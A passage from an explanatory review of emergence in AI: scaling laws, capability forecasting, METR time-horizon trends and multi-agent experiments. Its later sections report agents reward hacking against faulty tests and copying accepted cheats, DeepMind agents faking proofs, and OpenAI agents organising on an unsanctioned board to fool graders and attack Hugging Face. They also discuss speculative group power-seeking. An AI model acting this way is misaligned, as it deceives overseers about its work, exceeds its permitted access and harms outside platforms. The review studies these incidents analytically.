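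Other theories derive a power law in different ways. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from word frequencies and lists the assumptions needed at each step. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) starts from superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has dimensions. The squared overlap between randomly chosen directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so the interference between features, and with it the loss, should fall as 1/m. In public language models the measured exponent for m was 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a matching exponent does not identify the mechanism, and suggests testing whether changes in interference predict changes in loss.

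Power-law scaling can appear even when the training data has no power-law structure. Cagnetta and colleagues note that *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found it in networks trained on artificial sequences such as random walks on graphs. Because so many processes can produce the same curve, its shape alone is little evidence of the underlying process, much as McKenzie observed of successful large-scale theories in physics.

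### Is a scaling law an effective theory?

The case for treating scaling laws as large-scale regularities is that they predict a model's loss from its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used, without using the values of its billions of weights. Only two of these three quantities are independent, because computation is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The network's shape and the random seed affect the loss much less. Engineers use scaling laws to plan expensive training runs, much as they use fluid dynamics to design pipes.

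The constants in scaling laws change with the data and the architecture. This is a common objection to treating the laws as large-scale regularities, but they could still be regularities even if nobody could predict the changes, just as water and honey obey the same equations despite differing in viscosity. Cagnetta and colleagues weaken the objection further by deriving one of the constants from the data.

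A bigger problem is that N and D do not summarise the values of a model's weights in the way that a gas's temperature summarises the motion of its molecules. A developer chooses N and D before training. The law also has no rule for getting from one state to the next. Carroll and Parola's condition compares two routes to a future macrostate, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives one number for a finished model. In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) make the related point that complexity scientists usually study change over time, while research on language models varies size, data and training steps. A scaling law resembles the biological rule relating an animal's metabolic rate to its body mass, which holds across many species but does not predict what any one animal will do next.

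Krakauer and colleagues treat this kind of regularity as a baseline. They would count a break in scaling as evidence of emergence if systems of different sizes needed different exponents because their internal organisation had changed. Looking for breaks is reasonable, but the quantisation model shows that a smooth average can hide any number of internal changes. A break can also have a more ordinary cause, such as a shortage of training data. This may be why the largest Pythia model that Michaud and colleagues tested departed from the trend, since all the models had trained on about the same amount of text.

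The best candidate for an effective theory describes the whole course of training. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained each model for the length of time that made the best use of its compute. They subtracted the unavoidable loss from each loss curve and divided the result by its final value. When plotted against the fraction of training completed, the curves for models of different sizes matched almost exactly.

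A sum of two power laws, one in parameters and one in data, explains why. At the best training length, the two terms stay in a fixed proportion as models grow, so the ratio of a model's avoidable loss partway through training to its final avoidable loss doesn't depend on its size. If both exponents were 0.3, for example, every model's avoidable loss halfway through training would be (2^0.3 + 1)/2 ≈ 1.12 times its final value.

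Qiu and colleagues also predicted the effect of a different learning-rate schedule. Their equation adds a correction proportional to the change in learning rate and to the noise in the training steps. The same fitted constant worked across schedules, model sizes and training lengths. For a given schedule, the ratio of this noise to the avoidable loss depended on the fraction of training completed and hardly at all on model size. The loss, the learning rate and the stage of training are therefore nearly enough to describe training without tracking individual weights.

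This is evidence for emergence in the complexity-science sense, but it concerns training rather than the trained model's abilities. The transformers had only about 10 million to 80 million parameters and learned to predict encoded images or chess moves. The collapse also failed when the researchers scaled the learning rate or the amount of data badly, and nobody has shown that the description is closed.

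### Reinforcement learning and computation at run time

Like every effective theory, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has a limited range of application, and it covers only pre-training. Reinforcement learning aims to raise a model's success rate, which cannot exceed 100%, so the curve of success rate against computation must eventually flatten. Progress also depends on the starting model. Over 10,000 attempts, a model that succeeds once in ten receives about 1,000 rewards, while one that succeeds once in 10,000 receives about one. A scaling law for reinforcement learning would therefore need to include the initial success rate, the choice of tasks and how they are graded, as well as computation.

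Developers can also use more computation when a model answers a question. *From Approximation to Emergence* discusses sampling several answers, checking them, searching through lines of reasoning, and dividing a computation budget between training and use. The simplest case is repeated sampling with a perfect checker. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. For a question with p = 0.05, this chance falls from 95% after one attempt to 0.6% after 100.

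Averaging over many questions changes the shape of the curve. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), or 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. This is the same curve as in the 1,000-skills example, although the model does not change between attempts. If every question had p above one half, the average would fall exponentially instead, and it would level off above zero if some questions were impossible for the model. The exponent of a run-time scaling law can therefore depend as much on the mix of questions as on the model.

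## How well particular abilities can be predicted

Scaling laws predict a model's average error, but people who build, regulate or buy language models mostly want to know what a model will be able to do. This involves four separate predictions: the model's pre-training loss, its score on an existing benchmark, whether it will have an ability that nobody has tested for, and what will happen when people use it. Success in predicting one of these is weak evidence that the others can be predicted. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a similar range of predictions, from whether one answer will be right to where the whole field will be in several years.

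### Extrapolating from smaller runs

OpenAI predicted both GPT-4's loss and its score on a benchmark. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a scaling law to small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI used this law to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and the prediction was very accurate.

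The benchmark was HumanEval, which asks a model to write short Python functions. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, where C is training computation and α and k are positive constants:

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

On this measure, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so early progress is visible. The small models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

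The method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, so it can't reveal an ability that small models lack. Trends can also reverse. On Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones before GPT-4, but GPT-4 did well.

Outside OpenAI, forecasts of pass rates have had a shorter range. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the largest Pythia model's pass rate on school mathematics problems. Their forecasts were reliable only when they included results from models trained with at least about a hundredth of its computation. Even then, the error in the logarithm of the pass rate was about 10%. For a true pass rate of 5%, that would mean a forecast of 3.7%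 or 6.7%.

Small runs can also give misleading results if researchers choose the training settings badly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. They saw no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, but obtained an accurate one with 256. An apparent break in a scaling law may therefore come from poor tuning.

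### Counting rare successes

Because most tests are too small to detect rare successes, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured success rates by sampling answers to each problem until one or two passed, up to a limit of 100,000. The number of passes divided by the number of attempts estimates the success rate. If the loss on every token of the answer falls towards zero as the same power of the number of parameters, N, then:

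success rate = e^(−cN^(−a))

Here c and a are positive constants. Hu and colleagues fitted this formula to each problem separately, because the success rate on easy problems approaches 100% while the rate on hard ones is still near zero. Where successes were too rare, they also used the loss on a reference answer.

Researchers used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that a model with 2.4 billion would pass 5.987% of the time on HumanEval. It passed 5.990% of the time, which made this their most accurate forecast. For a second series of models, trained on different data, the forecast was 4.40% and the result 4.28%. On a task of naming films from emojis, the forecast was 19% too high. The forecasts also covered a short range, since the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much computation as the next largest.

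On five of eight further tasks, which tested in-context learning with unusual patterns, success grew faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several ways of solving a problem, and that one which starts out worse may improve faster. In this invented example, each method follows the formula exactly:

| Relative model size | Success with method A | Success with method B |
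|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | almost 0 |
| 10 | 14% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 90% |

Fitted to the two smallest models, the formula would predict 61% for the largest, but that model could reach 90% by using method B. Hu and colleagues' two-method formula matched the measured curves well, but they fitted it after seeing the results and did not look for the two methods inside the models. They also proved that requiring several correct steps makes improvement slow down, because the hardest step eventually limits progress, so this requirement can't explain the acceleration on these five tasks.

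The sampling method also doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because lucky guesses hide small improvements.

### Fine-tuning small models

It is harder to predict when models will start to do better than guessing on a task that every current model fails. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that some models whose pre-training loss is too high for them to beat guessing when prompted can do so after fine-tuning on the task. With more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models can beat guessing.

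Researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters on different numbers of examples and, for each number, found the loss at which the model began to succeed. They fitted a curve to these thresholds and extended it down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast the loss at which a model that had only been prompted would begin to succeed. They checked this forecast against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

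They counted a forecast as correct if the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. By this standard, they could predict the threshold for MMLU and the school mathematics problems from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it. For the tests of common sense and grammar, they needed models trained with about half.

A error of 0.1 in predicted loss can be a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues also forecast when models in the LLaMA 2 family would begin to solve the problems in APPS, a difficult coding benchmark. They put the threshold at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and estimated that reaching it would require about 325 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 could correspond to a difference of hundreds of billions of parameters. Nobody could check the forecast, because no LLaMA 2 model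 is that large.

### Comparing public models

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared 77 public models from 21 families instead of training new ones. The models' scores on standard benchmarks were so closely correlated that three combinations of scores captured about 97% of the variation. The first, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% alone. Within each family, this average rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation, but families differed in how much computation they needed to reach a given level.

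Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve relating the three combinations to the score on another task. They used the weaker models to predict the stronger ones' scores on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and questions in Persian. The predictions were accurate, and much better than those based on computation alone. They published their fitted curves in May 2024, and the curves still worked when they checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

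This is good evidence that sparse data made some jumps look more abrupt than they were. It is weaker evidence that anyone can forecast a model's abilities before the model exists, because the method uses the stronger model's own scores on the standard benchmarks, which a forecaster would have to predict first.

Kearns (2025) adds in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the main combination of scores is mostly a proxy for model size and does not identify a distinct ability. An alternative method that separates size from ability was more accurate at predicting scores on unseen benchmarks.

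### Why many benchmark scores resist prediction

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose the probability of the right option rises from 0.02 to 0.04 as a model grows, and the probability of a wrong option rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The model is now twice as likely to produce the right answer, but its score on the question has fallen from 1 to 0.

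*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in five model families on 12 benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with computation (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers divided the right option's probability by the total for all the options. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and accuracy was even less predictable. A smooth metric therefore doesn't guarantee a predictable score. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest also modelling how the probabilities of wrong options change with scale.

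*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed 46 tasks from an earlier experiment and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend. Results also depended on the experimental details. Performance on a set of common-sense questions improved smoothly in one experiment but rose and fell in another, where the questions had fewer answer choices. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training data looked better.

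The 39% figure describes one set of models and tasks, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. Some trends may appear only over a wider range of scale, as happened with one set of yes-or-no questions in the same review. Still, the result shows that forecasters can't assume the score on a given task will change smoothly whenever the loss does.

### What models gain after pre-training

Even a perfect forecast of a pre-trained model would not be enough to predict what people can get it to do, because developers and users can change its input, connect it to other software or train it further.

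Chain-of-thought prompting lets a model build on the steps it has already written instead of reaching the answer all at once. Self-consistency samples several such solutions and takes the most common answer. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, a majority of five independent answers will be right 68% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers this to 32%.

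Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves for school mathematics problems with and without techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and voting. They could predict the gains in strong models from the results of weak ones. As models' general ability increased, the gain from chain-of-thought prompting grew much more than the gain from voting. A technique that does nothing for small models can therefore have a predictable benefit for large ones.

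Tools add abilities that a model's parameters need not contain. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can write a short program for a computer to run. Tools also raise scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning in many fields. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gives 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them as the starting scores for a set of forecasts made that year.

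The effects of later training vary. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer, made no difference to GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has since produced large gains in coding and mathematics. Snell and colleagues could not tell whether their fine-tuning brought out abilities the models already had or sped up the learning of new ones.

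A forecast of an ability should specify the prompt, the tools, any further training and the number of attempts. In the Pythia experiments, raising the number of attempts from one to 10,000 roughly tripled the exponent in the scaling law for mathematics problems.

### Trends over calendar time

Many forecasts now ignore scale and extend a trend in the best models' results over time. The most widely followed trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each of a set of tasks, mainly in software. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025, METR found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

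METR (2026) revised its estimates in January, using more long tasks. The revision cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 and raised the estimated time horizon of the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, to 5 hours 20 minutes. Forecasts depend heavily on which trend is used. After another year, that horizon would be about 17 hours if it doubled every seven months and about 37 hours if it doubled every 131 days.

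*I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, which is between these two figures. About a month later, the forecaster already thought it was too low. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computation. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days as of October 2026, so the estimates showed no slowdown by then, though they left out several of the newest models.

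The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time would stay the same if all the horizons were off by the same factor. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Metavert reports that at least 16% of apparent successes on the longest tasks turned out on review to be illegitimate.

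A trend in performance over time reflects both larger scale and every other improvement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines the results of many benchmarks into one measure of ability and extends the trend three years into the future. Every model that advanced this trend after October 2024 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering. Extending the trend assumes that developers will keep finding improvements of some kind at the same pace.

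### The case of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model must work out how to succeed in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while frontier models scored under 1%.

If a model released eight months later scored, say, 70% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to the model, that would be a very large gain, but it would not be evidence that the capability jumps with scale. Showing such a jump would require comparing models that differ only in scale. The two models would probably also differ in training, and developers would have had eight months to prepare for a test they now knew about. Scale couldn't explain the 30-point gap between the later model's two scores, because the same model would have produced both.

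Scores from two dates are also weak evidence of the shape of the curve between them. Suppose the odds of passing a test are 1 to 99 in March and double every month. The pass rate will be 1% in March, 14% in July and 72% in November, with no abrupt change along the way. But a forecaster in March who had only scores near zero could not have measured the doubling rate, so a gradual improvement can still come as a surprise.

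### Untested abilities and effects in the world

All of these methods need a test, so someone has to think of an ability, write tasks that require it and decide what counts as success. Berti and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues (2024) that uses simpler tasks as early indicators of a later ability. Emergent abilities were harder to predict this way than others, but not impossible. A researcher still has to name the later ability before looking for indicators of it.

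Progress on familiar tests is also an uncertain guide to other kinds of ability. METR's latest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The steady growth of time horizons on software tasks gave no reason to expect these results.

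Effects in the world are even harder to predict, because they depend on what people ask models to do and how they use the results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Because the comparison is between different kinds of task and relies on estimated horizons for newer models, it is better evidence against applying the trend directly to everyday research than against METR's measurements.

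Even AI's present effects are difficult to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, with extensive access to internal evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't use it to check forecasts of how fast AI will speed up research.

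## Emergent behaviour in groups of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, for example by running programs or sending messages. When several agents interact, researchers can read the messages they exchange, count how many agents make each choice, and change which agents interact. This makes a group easier to test for emergence in the complexity-science sense than a single model.

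| | Capability jump in one model | Behaviour of a group |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Parameters, neurons or attention heads, depending on the researcher | Agents |
| Whole | One trained model, which researchers compare with other models | The group |
| What researchers vary | Parameters, training data and computation | Number of agents, their links and their prompts |
| What they measure | Score on a test | Choices and messages over time |
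| Possible macro variables | Hidden in the network's activations | Visible, such as the share of agents that hold an opinion |

Researchers can add agents to a group without changing the other agents' parameters, whereas developers have to train a new model to get a larger one. Researchers can also vary a group's size separately from other conditions, such as the share of agents that never change their choice. This lets them look for a phase transition much as a physicist would, which they can't do with graphs of test scores against scale.

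### Conventions that nobody chose

In the naming game, players meet in random pairs and try to choose the same word. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play it with a list of ten letters. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters but did not mention a larger group, and nothing rewarded agreement across the group. Even so, the whole group came to use one letter with all four language models they tried. Groups of 200 also settled on one letter.

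Groups settled on some letters more often than others. When the list contained the whole alphabet, they settled on A because individual agents already preferred it. But groups could also be biased when individual agents were not. Offered only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no past encounters chose M 51% of the time, not significantly different from half. By their third encounter, they chose it 56% of the time. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, and then Q when its partner played M, returned to M in 85% of cases. With the letters swapped, it returned to Q in only 45%. Repeated encounters amplified this difference until the whole group used M.

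The group's bias was therefore present in how single agents respond to their memories, but a test of agents with empty memories would not detect it. This is weak emergence, because the rules for the individual agents determine the group's bias.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% (a majority), depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter with no committed agents, so there is clearly no single tipping point for AI agents in general. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

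Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents may be reproducing material about such games from their training text. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice that had worked. They also argue that agreement is trivial because the program has a built-in rule favouring the last word on which a pair matched.

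In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models treated their opponents as a single player. If every agent had stuck with its first successful letter, different pairs would have stuck with different letters, and the group would never have agreed. Knowing the game also doesn't determine which letter will win or explain why a minority can overturn the group's choice. The reply is good on the choice of letter but weaker on agreement itself, which training on accounts of human games may have made easier. But the origin of the agents' habits doesn't affect whether the group has a reduced description.

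### Equations for a group

Some of the same researchers looked for such a description in a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). They tabulated how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory, then used the table to simulate very large groups without running the model each time. They checked that the results agreed with those from live agents.

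Chance affected the outcome less as groups grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs in small groups and every run in very large ones. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Group size could also reverse a preference, as single Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay" but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

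For very large groups, Flint and colleagues used an equation for x_k, the share of agents that have memory k:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term removes agents whose memories change, and the second adds agents that acquire memory k. The equation does not track which agent has which memory, yet it predicts which word a group will settle on and reproduces the two cases in which large Llama groups never settled on one.

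*Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that group size similarly affects how many committed members are needed to overturn a convention. This number can vary a lot from run to run in small groups, but it is stable in large ones.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found a description with only one variable. In a typical run, 50 agents each supported one of two opinions, a or b. At each step, the researchers told one randomly chosen agent what all the others supported and asked it to choose again. Agents kept no memory of earlier steps. The macro variable is the balance of opinion:

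m = (N_a − N_b)/N

N_a and N_b are the numbers of agents that support each opinion, and N is the total. The probability that an agent chose a was close to:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The parameter β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures how much they favour opinion a. The formula fitted almost all combinations of nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, with different values of β and h for each. Physicists use the same formula in a simple model of a magnet.

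Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses a 60% of the time. If all the others support b, it chooses a only 3% of the time. A large group that starts almost entirely on b will therefore stay there, with about 97% supporting b, although every agent slightly favours a. If h is above about 0.27, that state disappears and the group moves to a from any starting point.

To test the theory, De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% of agents holding the opinion they would not normally have chosen. The formula correctly predicted which pairs of opinions would lead groups to stay there and which would lead them to move back.

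This is the clearest case of emergence in the complexity-science sense among groups of AI agents, but the experiment's design made that result likely. Each agent sees every other agent's opinion and remembers nothing, so the chance that m rises or falls can depend only on m, unless the order in which the prompt lists opinions matters. This makes m a closed description of the group, for much the same reason that the molecule count is a closed description of the Ehrenfest gas. The experiments showed the shape of the curve and provided evidence that it predicts what groups do. The good fit alone doesn't show that agents resemble magnets, because statisticians routinely use the same S-curve for choices between two options.

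De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. In one case, adding 35 such agents to a group of 50 permanently switched the group's opinion. No agent remembered them, but their effect persisted in the opinions of the remaining agents. With a different pair of opinions, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The theory predicted these tipping points well on average. Thirty-five is a large number to add to a group of 50, though De Marzo and colleagues say that small numbers of adversarial agents can tip a group.

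### Synergy in a guessing game

A group in full agreement, like the idealised magnet described earlier, has a simple description but no synergy. Riedl and Rosas note that perfectly synchronised or cloned agents can supply only redundant information. Synergy requires agents to behave differently from one another.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in a game where identical behaviour fails. Ten agents each guess a whole number, and the total has to match a hidden target. They can't see one another's guesses, don't know how many others are playing and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the total is 20 too low and all ten agents add 5, it becomes 30 too high. If they then all subtract 5, it is 20 too low again. The group would succeed if four agents added 5 and the others kept their guesses.

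Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents on each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave only the rules. The persona prompt also gave each agent an occupation, a personality and a set of values. The third prompt combined personas with an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

Riedl calculated Psi with the group's error as the macro variable. Because a positive Psi alone doesn't show synergy, Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. About 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, which is no more than expected by chance. The combined evidence from all groups was very strong (p < 10⁻¹⁶), which suggests a small effect spread over many groups. Synergy between pairs of agents also exceeded its shuffled baseline under all three prompts.

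The prompts affected how agents coordinated. Agents with personas differed from one another more consistently, with some repeatedly guessing lower than others. Only when agents were told to think about others did the combined guesses of three agents help predict the group's next error. However, three agents' guesses predicted it no better than those of the best pair among them, so the instruction seems to have produced alignment rather than synergy among three agents.

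Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts, so better coordination by these measures did not clearly make groups better at the game. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with high levels of both did better. This finding is plausible, since a team needs a common aim as well as different roles, but the evidence comes from one task and a statistical model, and synergy was not manipulated directly.

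### How cheating spreads

Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how it spreads. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions told them not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete.

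Vaid found that 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. A later experiment traced this cheating, which Vaid calls spontaneous, to the prompt rather than the group. The prompt had included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

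Vaid studied larger groups by building 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share in that later round was 12%.

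Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of causation than the team experiments. Vaid did not choose which neighbours would cheat after the first one, so agents near a cheater may have differed in other ways, such as how many failures they had seen. In a separate test, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. The spread also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the networks.

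Vaid considers whether an accepted cheat acts as permission or just shows agents a method that works. When agents saw an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, which suggests that approval matters. But 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats they saw, so approval is not necessary. Behaviour also depends on the model, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

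The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar process among mathematical agents at Google DeepMind. One agent found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining the symbols in it. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques.

### Agents that organised themselves

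In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, and each was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the grading program. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR thinks their main aim was to learn how the grading worked.

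The group developed a division of labour. The agent that started the board handed its work to a successor, which Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes as better resourced. The successor sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to the successor. Agents also adopted shared commands such as HOLD and VETO, and some ran experiments that risked their own task to get information for the rest.

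No person designed this organisation, and METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. The group is therefore a good example of emergence in the loose sense, where a whole has properties that its parts lack. There is much less evidence that it has a reduced description. METR counted different types of message over time, but nobody has shown that these counts predict what the group will do next. Unlike the naming game, the group also had a coordinator, which produced much of the order.

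William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. That and the lack of a control group in a single incident make it hard to tell how much the group changed their behaviour. Anderson also reports OpenAI's view that the agents deferred to one another partly because they were trained to work under an orchestrator, an agent that directs others.

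### Emergent agency

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss whether a group could become an agent in its own right, with abilities or goals that its members lack. New abilities could appear if members made up for one another's limits, such as narrow expertise or poor long-term memory. A group might also come to seek power or preserve itself because this was useful to the group, even if it wasn't useful to any member. Hammond and colleagues call discussion of such effects "quite speculative" because they are difficult to identify in theory and in practice.

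The OpenAI incident is some evidence for collective abilities, but a group can achieve more than one agent just by doing more work. William Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which swarms of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as single agents did when both generated the same amount of text. He thinks coordination may help more in real attacks, since agents can work at the same time and combine their findings.

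The evidence for a collective goal is weaker. A general way to fool the grader would have helped each agent with its own task, so the agents' individual goals are enough to explain the joint project. It is harder to explain this way why some agents put their own tasks at risk, but they may have been following the coordinator's instructions. To support a claim of emergent agency, researchers would need to show that attributing a goal to the group predicts its behaviour better than the members' own goals and instructions do.

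### Is the group responsible?

Copies of the same model can behave alike without influencing one another, so a shared preference can easily look like a convention, as it did in the groups that settled on the letter A. Experimenters can check for shared preferences by testing agents alone or with an empty record, as Vaid did. They should also mix different models, because groups of near-identical agents may agree more easily than mixed ones. The naming-game and opinion experiments used a single model in each group.

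Prompts can also supply the structure that researchers then find. De Marzo and colleagues told every agent the opinions of the whole group, so their experiment can't show that agreement arises from local encounters. Riedl instructed agents to think about others, which directly encouraged coordination. These are legitimate ways to study what causes group behaviour, but "spontaneous" is a poor description of the behaviour they produce.

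This problem is worse in the simulated societies that companies build and publicise, such as Emergence World. Their designers choose the roles, rules and resources, and the companies have a commercial reason to publicise the most striking events. Readers can't tell from one long run whether a dramatic event would happen again, or which design choice caused it. These simulations can suggest hypotheses, but they are weak evidence of emergence unless their designers run them many times, change one condition at a time and report the uneventful runs too.

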